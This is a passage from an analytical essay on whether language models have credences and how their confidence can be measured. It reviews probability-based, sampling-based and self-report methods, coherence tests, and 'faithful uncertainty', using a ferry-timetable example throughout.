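They think that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally. They argue that the word can't just be shorthand for the probability of the next token, since researchers also attribute confidence in claims about the world. They also argue that researchers want more than useful numbers. Many want honest models, and recognise that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own for an honest report to match.

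Whether models have credences is less clear. Keeling and Street use the term for mental states of the same kind as people's, which help to explain behaviour, though in different hardware. The best argument they consider is that credences would explain what models can do. A model that navigates a simulated building by text commands and then describes the rooms may have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it may rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes that recover the truth of statements from hidden states don't settle the question, because they would also work on a model that had only desires, if it tended to desire what was true. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

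Even if credences exist, current methods may miss them. A self-report is a random draw, so the same model may report 70% on one run and 90% on the next. Repeated sampling averages this out, but the result depends on software settings that can change while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a model gives the token for 14:10 a probability of 0.6 and the token for 14:40 a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of the samples will be 14:10. At 0.5 this becomes 69%, and at 2 it becomes 55%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5, every sample is 14:10.

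Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. This makes sense for a model trained only to predict text, but less clearly for a chatbot, whose later training changed those probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5 to make one assistant's probabilities match its success rate, and nothing in the network identifies either temperature as the one that reveals a credence. Keeling and Street also point out that any choice of settings still requires an explanation of why the spread of answers should reflect a credence.

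In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared self-reported confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Within a task, the correlation across questions averaged only 0.135. The researchers treat neither measure as the true uncertainty, and they describe self-reports as a lossy channel, which can preserve some of the ranking of questions when the reported values are spread out but loses it when the model gives nearly everything an 8 or a 10. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with both measures reflecting one underlying state, which self-reports capture only on a very coarse scale, but also with there being no such state.

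### Reading belief from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition that would make credences easy to measure. Ask the model whether a proposition p is the case, and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Do the same for all the ways it might dissent. The model's credence in p is then

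cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether the ferry sails at 14:10. It assigns a total probability of 0.60 to the forms of "yes", 0.15 to the forms of "no", and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. The definition works for any proposition and uses only the model's own probabilities.

Keeling and Street reject this formula. They accept that it should leave out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", but object that it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the question. This is a serious problem for abstention. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.08, "no" 0.02 and "I'm not sure" 0.90, the formula still assigns the model 80% credence in "yes", although the model would answer "I'm not sure" nine times out of ten. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, and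 there is no rule for choosing the right wording.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out such phrases so that they can ask whether a model that writes "I'm quite sure" has a high credence. They couldn't ask this if the phrase helped to define the credence. This defence is fair for "I'm quite sure that it does", which contains an ordinary "yes", but weak for "I'm not sure", which contains neither a yes nor a no. They also limit the definition to *revealed* belief, because it would give the wrong result for a model that answers contrary to its beliefs.

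Hofweber and colleagues don't think the formula's number measures a belief in every model. A state can carry information without being a belief, as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict the text badly, whether or not they are true, so such a model has no beliefs in this sense. Training that rewards truthfulness, or training on text selected for being true, can change what the states are for.

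A camera could also give a vision-language model states that ought to match the world, for example if the model receives live pictures of a harbour. Training on pictures alone is not enough, and Hofweber and colleagues give comic books as an example of images with no proper connection to the world. They also concede that human raters can reward only what they believe is true, so the link to truth may be indirect.

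### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for describing an internal representation, together with a probe that reads it, as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the probe's readings are mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
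- *Coherence*: the readings fit together, so that a high reading for a statement goes with a low one for its negation, and rephrasing a statement changes little.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation to decide what to write.

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that researchers can label. A probe trained on settled facts might instead detect which statements are easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is not enough either, because other properties of statements, such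 as being believed by most Westerners, are also fairly coherent.

The clerk's program could do well on accuracy, and perhaps on uniformity if the log is varied enough, but it fails on use because the model would give exactly the same answers if the office deleted the program. The office could connect the program to a threshold, and the combined system would then use the forecasts to decide when to abstain. The forecasts would still carry no information about how strongly the model itself favours 14:10.

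Whether the model uses a representation is also the hardest condition to test. A plural noun makes a language model write "are" instead of "is", so researchers can easily check whether editing the model's representation of "plural" changes the verb as expected. Beliefs don't affect replies in such a simple way, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently.

### What a useful score can do without

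An engineer may reply that it doesn't matter whether there is a belief behind the score, because the threshold rule only needs the score to be calibrated and to discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers.

Keeling and Street consider this deflationary view and reject it as an account of what researchers *mean*, but their objection doesn't rule it out as advice about what researchers need. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves accept that people can sometimes trust a system without looking inside it, if its uncertainty estimates are reliable. For a port that can keep checking answers against the real timetable, the deflationary view seems right, and the clerk's program may be the best tool available.

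If a model's "I'm 90% sure" is only an output that tends to go with right answers, it can be badly calibrated, but it can't misrepresent the model's own uncertainty. The main drawback of this view is that it leaves no room for the idea of an honest report. A developer who wants to know whether a model hides doubts from its users has to assume that the model has doubts in the first place.

The deflationary view also gives up one reason to expect the score to keep working. The clerk's program has no basis for a forecast about a kind of board that isn't in the log. A score based on how strongly the model favours its answer exists for every question, and the consistency tracking that Yax and colleagues found also held for unfamiliar questions. That is an advantage only if the strength of the preference is related to whether the answer is right. The deflationary engineer can reply that this has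 to be checked anyway, and that the check doesn't require any claim about belief.

### When samples stand in for credences

Many methods treat variation between a model's answers as its uncertainty about the world. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. It distinguishes the model's credence that an answer is correct from the probability that the model will generate that answer. The credence concerns a fixed fact the model is unsure of, such as when the ferry sails, while the generation probability comes from the software's random sampling of tokens. The paper calls the assumption that the two are equal *sampling faithfulness*. Liu and Cohan's study of phrases such as "probably" relied on a similar assumption, and so does semantic entropy when it is read as a measure of what the model is unsure about.

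One reason to doubt sampling faithfulness is that rewarding only right answers in training favours a model that gives the same answer every time. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 in 14:10, 0.35 in 14:40 and 0.25 in 15:10, and these match how often each time is right. If it generates answers in those proportions, it is right 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If it always answers 14:10, it is right 40% of the time. Its samples would then agree completely, and an observer who relied on sampling faithfulness would put its credence in 14:10 at 100% instead of 40%.

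The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model's answers vary even though it represents the correct one internally. For example, a model trained to imitate text may give an outdated sailing time in 30% of its samples because 30% of the web pages it learned from still list that time, even if another part of the network represents which timetable is current.

### Testing whether the numbers fit together

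Nobody can observe a model's credences directly to compare them with its samples. Matta and colleagues therefore use three of their tests to check whether a set of confidence scores could be anyone's credences, given the rules of probability.

*Normalisation* requires a model's confidences in all the possible answers to a question to add up to 1. If a model is 90% confident that a ferry sails at 14:10 and 80% confident that the same sailing is at 14:40, the sum is 1.7, which is at least 0.7 too high. Someone who treated these confidences as fair prices would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the ferry sails at 14:10, and 80 cents for a similar bet on 14:40. At most one bet can pay, so the buyer is certain to lose at least 70 cents.

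*Conjunction* applies to questions with two steps, such as "When does the first ferry leave for the island where this poet was born?" If a model is 80% confident of the island, and 70% confident of the time given that island, it should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% confident of the final answer reached that way.

*Entailment* requires the model to be no more confident about the whole question than about the second step with the right island already supplied, since that step is only part of the task.

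The researchers applied these tests to a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared three scores.

| | Self-report | Probability of "true" | Share of samples that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in normalisation | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0, by construction |
| Average error in conjunction | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
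| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

(The calibration error is a root-mean-square version of ECE, so it gives large gaps more weight.)

The self-reports look coherent on conjunction only because nearly all of them are close to 1. If a model reports a confidence of 1 in the island, the time and the final answer, it passes the test because 1 = 1 × 1. Entailment is just as easy to satisfy, because 1 is not higher than 1. A constant predictor would never break that rule, and the scores bunched at the extremes broke it on only 4.9% of questions. The self-reports fail on normalisation. When the model gave several different answers to one question, it reported near-certainty in each, so the confidences added up to roughly 6 instead of 1.

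The share of samples spans the whole range from 0 to 1, so it can violate entailment, and it did on 31.0% of questions. It also changed by 0.163 on average when the researchers reworded a question. They conclude that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or sampling faithfulness is false.

### Is 31% a measure of incoherence?

A third possibility is that the entailment test is wrong about some of these cases. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the poet was born on the northern island and has learned that the first ferry there leaves at 14:10, so its confidence in 14:10 is about 0.9. The poet was actually born on the southern island. When the researchers supply this fact, the model has to give a sailing time for an island it has learned little about, and its confidence in its best guess is 0.3.

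The test counts this as a violation because 0.9 is higher than 0.3. But a coherent person who had just learned something they had thought unlikely would report the same numbers. Matta and colleagues argue that the entailment follows from how the dataset is built, but it does so only when the model's answer to the whole question went through the right island. The conjunction test has the same weakness, because it would compare 0.9 with 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and count the difference as a large error.

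Chance may account for more of the violations. If a model's true probability were 0.8 on both questions, two sets of 16 samples would give the harder question the higher estimate about 41% of the time, which is a violation if any excess counts. The temperature can also create errors in conjunction. Suppose that a model's credences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.56, which are coherent because the third is the product of the first two, and that each question has two possible answers of one token each. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling probabilities become 0.94, 0.84 and 0.62. The product of the first two is now 0.80, which is 0.18 more than the third.

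Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise isn't the explanation, because the differences between reworded questions grew when they took more samples, but that was a separate test. They also ran the entailment test on five smaller or older models and found violation rates between 14% and 40%. The standard errors imply that each of these figures comes from only about 14 to 40 questions. The 31% may include a good deal of real incoherence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

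They also claim that a score must be coherent before it can be used for an abstention threshold, which is too strong. Chow's rule applies to one answer at a time and requires only calibration. In their own results, the score with the entailment violations was by far the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Coherence is necessary when software combines scores, for instance when it multiplies the chance of catching the ferry by the chance of catching the bus on the other side.

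### Incoherent beliefs or no beliefs

Other evidence of incoherence doesn't depend on sampling. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni's finding that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability. One natural conclusion is that the reported numbers don't reflect any credences the models actually have.

People break these axioms too, and hardly anyone infers that people have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that human beliefs are coherent *enough* for the theory to be useful, and they apply the same standard to models. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, which is possible only for something that has beliefs, whereas a toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it. So their definition of credence doesn't require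 a model's credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. On their account, a model whose credences don't add up to 1 still has beliefs, though faulty ones.

A drawback of this defence is that it makes the claim that a model has credences hard to refute. It is more useful to ask how much assuming those credences helps someone predict. If a model is 90% confident that the ferry sails at 14:10, an observer would like to infer that it is about 10% confident that the ferry doesn't, that it would give a similar figure if the question were reworded, and that it would advise a passenger to arrive by two o'clock. People meet such expectations often enough that attributing beliefs to them makes their behaviour much easier to predict. If a model's score fails most of these expectations, attributing credences to the model helps very little, whether or not the attribution is strictly false.

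A model may also be incoherent because the text it learned from contradicts itself. People learn from contradictory testimony too, but they can also check it by observation. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would contradict itself as well, and Hofweber and colleagues note that this makes failures of rationality hard to identify. As a remedy, they describe training a model from scratch on text whose contradictions the researchers control. In a companion study, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text.

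### Faithful uncertainty

If a model does have an internal confidence, its wording can match that confidence even when the confidence is inaccurate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the match between wording and internal confidence *faithful uncertainty*.

They propose that a model express its uncertainty in the answer, as in "I think it's 14:10, but check", instead of either abstaining or stating the answer flatly. Abstaining withholds many right answers when confidence separates right from wrong only moderately well. In a simulation with a calibrated score and an AUROC of 0.71, reducing wrong answers from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, they estimate that about 28% would be withheld.

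Their measure has three parts. A model's *intrinsic confidence* in an answer is the share of repeated samples that do not contradict it. The *decisiveness* of a reply is the probability that a reader would give the answer on the basis of the wording alone, which another language model estimates. For a reply with one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If six out of ten sampled answers are compatible with 14:10, the intrinsic confidence is 0.6. The answer "It sails at 14:10" might have a decisiveness of 0.95, which gives a faithfulness of 0.65. "It's probably 14:10, though I'm not certain" might have a decisiveness of 0.6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.

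Yona and colleagues average faithfulness separately at each level of confidence, then average the levels with equal weight, so that they can compare models that differ in how often they are confident. They report a score of 0.5 for wording that is independent of confidence, and scores typically between 0.5 and 0.7 for current leading models, which they describe as weak alignment.

Even that may overstate the match between wording and confidence. If confidence levels run evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, one that always sounds 80% sure scores 0.66, and one that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75. In all three cases the wording is independent of confidence, so a score of 0.7 doesn't prove that a model's wording follows its confidence at all. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be more informative.

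Intrinsic confidence also relies on agreement between samples, so it has the same problems as sampling faithfulness. An operator can set top-p so low that every sample is identical. The intrinsic confidence is then always 1, and a model that asserts everything without hedging scores as perfectly faithful even though its wording hasn't changed. Agolli warns that rewarding agreement between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessments can degrade either one. Similarly, training a model with a reward for matching its wording to its samples might teach it to hedge when its answers vary, or it might make its answers vary less.

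A model might also learn to hedge in the right places without drawing on its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its hedging would depend on the question rather than on how strongly the model favours its answer. Such a rule would resemble the clerk's program, except that it would be in the model's weights. A signal can therefore come from inside the network without reporting the model's own uncertainty. To test whether hedging reflects that uncertainty, researchers would have to change the model's internal confidence while keeping the question fixed, and see whether the wording changed.

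Faithfulness is easier to achieve than accuracy in one respect, because the model only has to match its wording to its own confidence and doesn't have to work out whether the answer is true. This also limits how much faithfulness helps a user, since a faithful answer can still be wrong. At the port that left last winter's timetable on the wall, the ferry now sails at 13:40. A model reads 14:10 from a sharp photograph of the timetable in ten samples out of ten, and replies without a hedge that the ferry sails at 14:10. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 and its decisiveness is close to 1, so it is almost perfectly faithful.

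Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and think only more knowledge can prevent them. The clerk's program might have caught this one if the log showed that the model's answers from this port had been wrong every day since the timetable changed.
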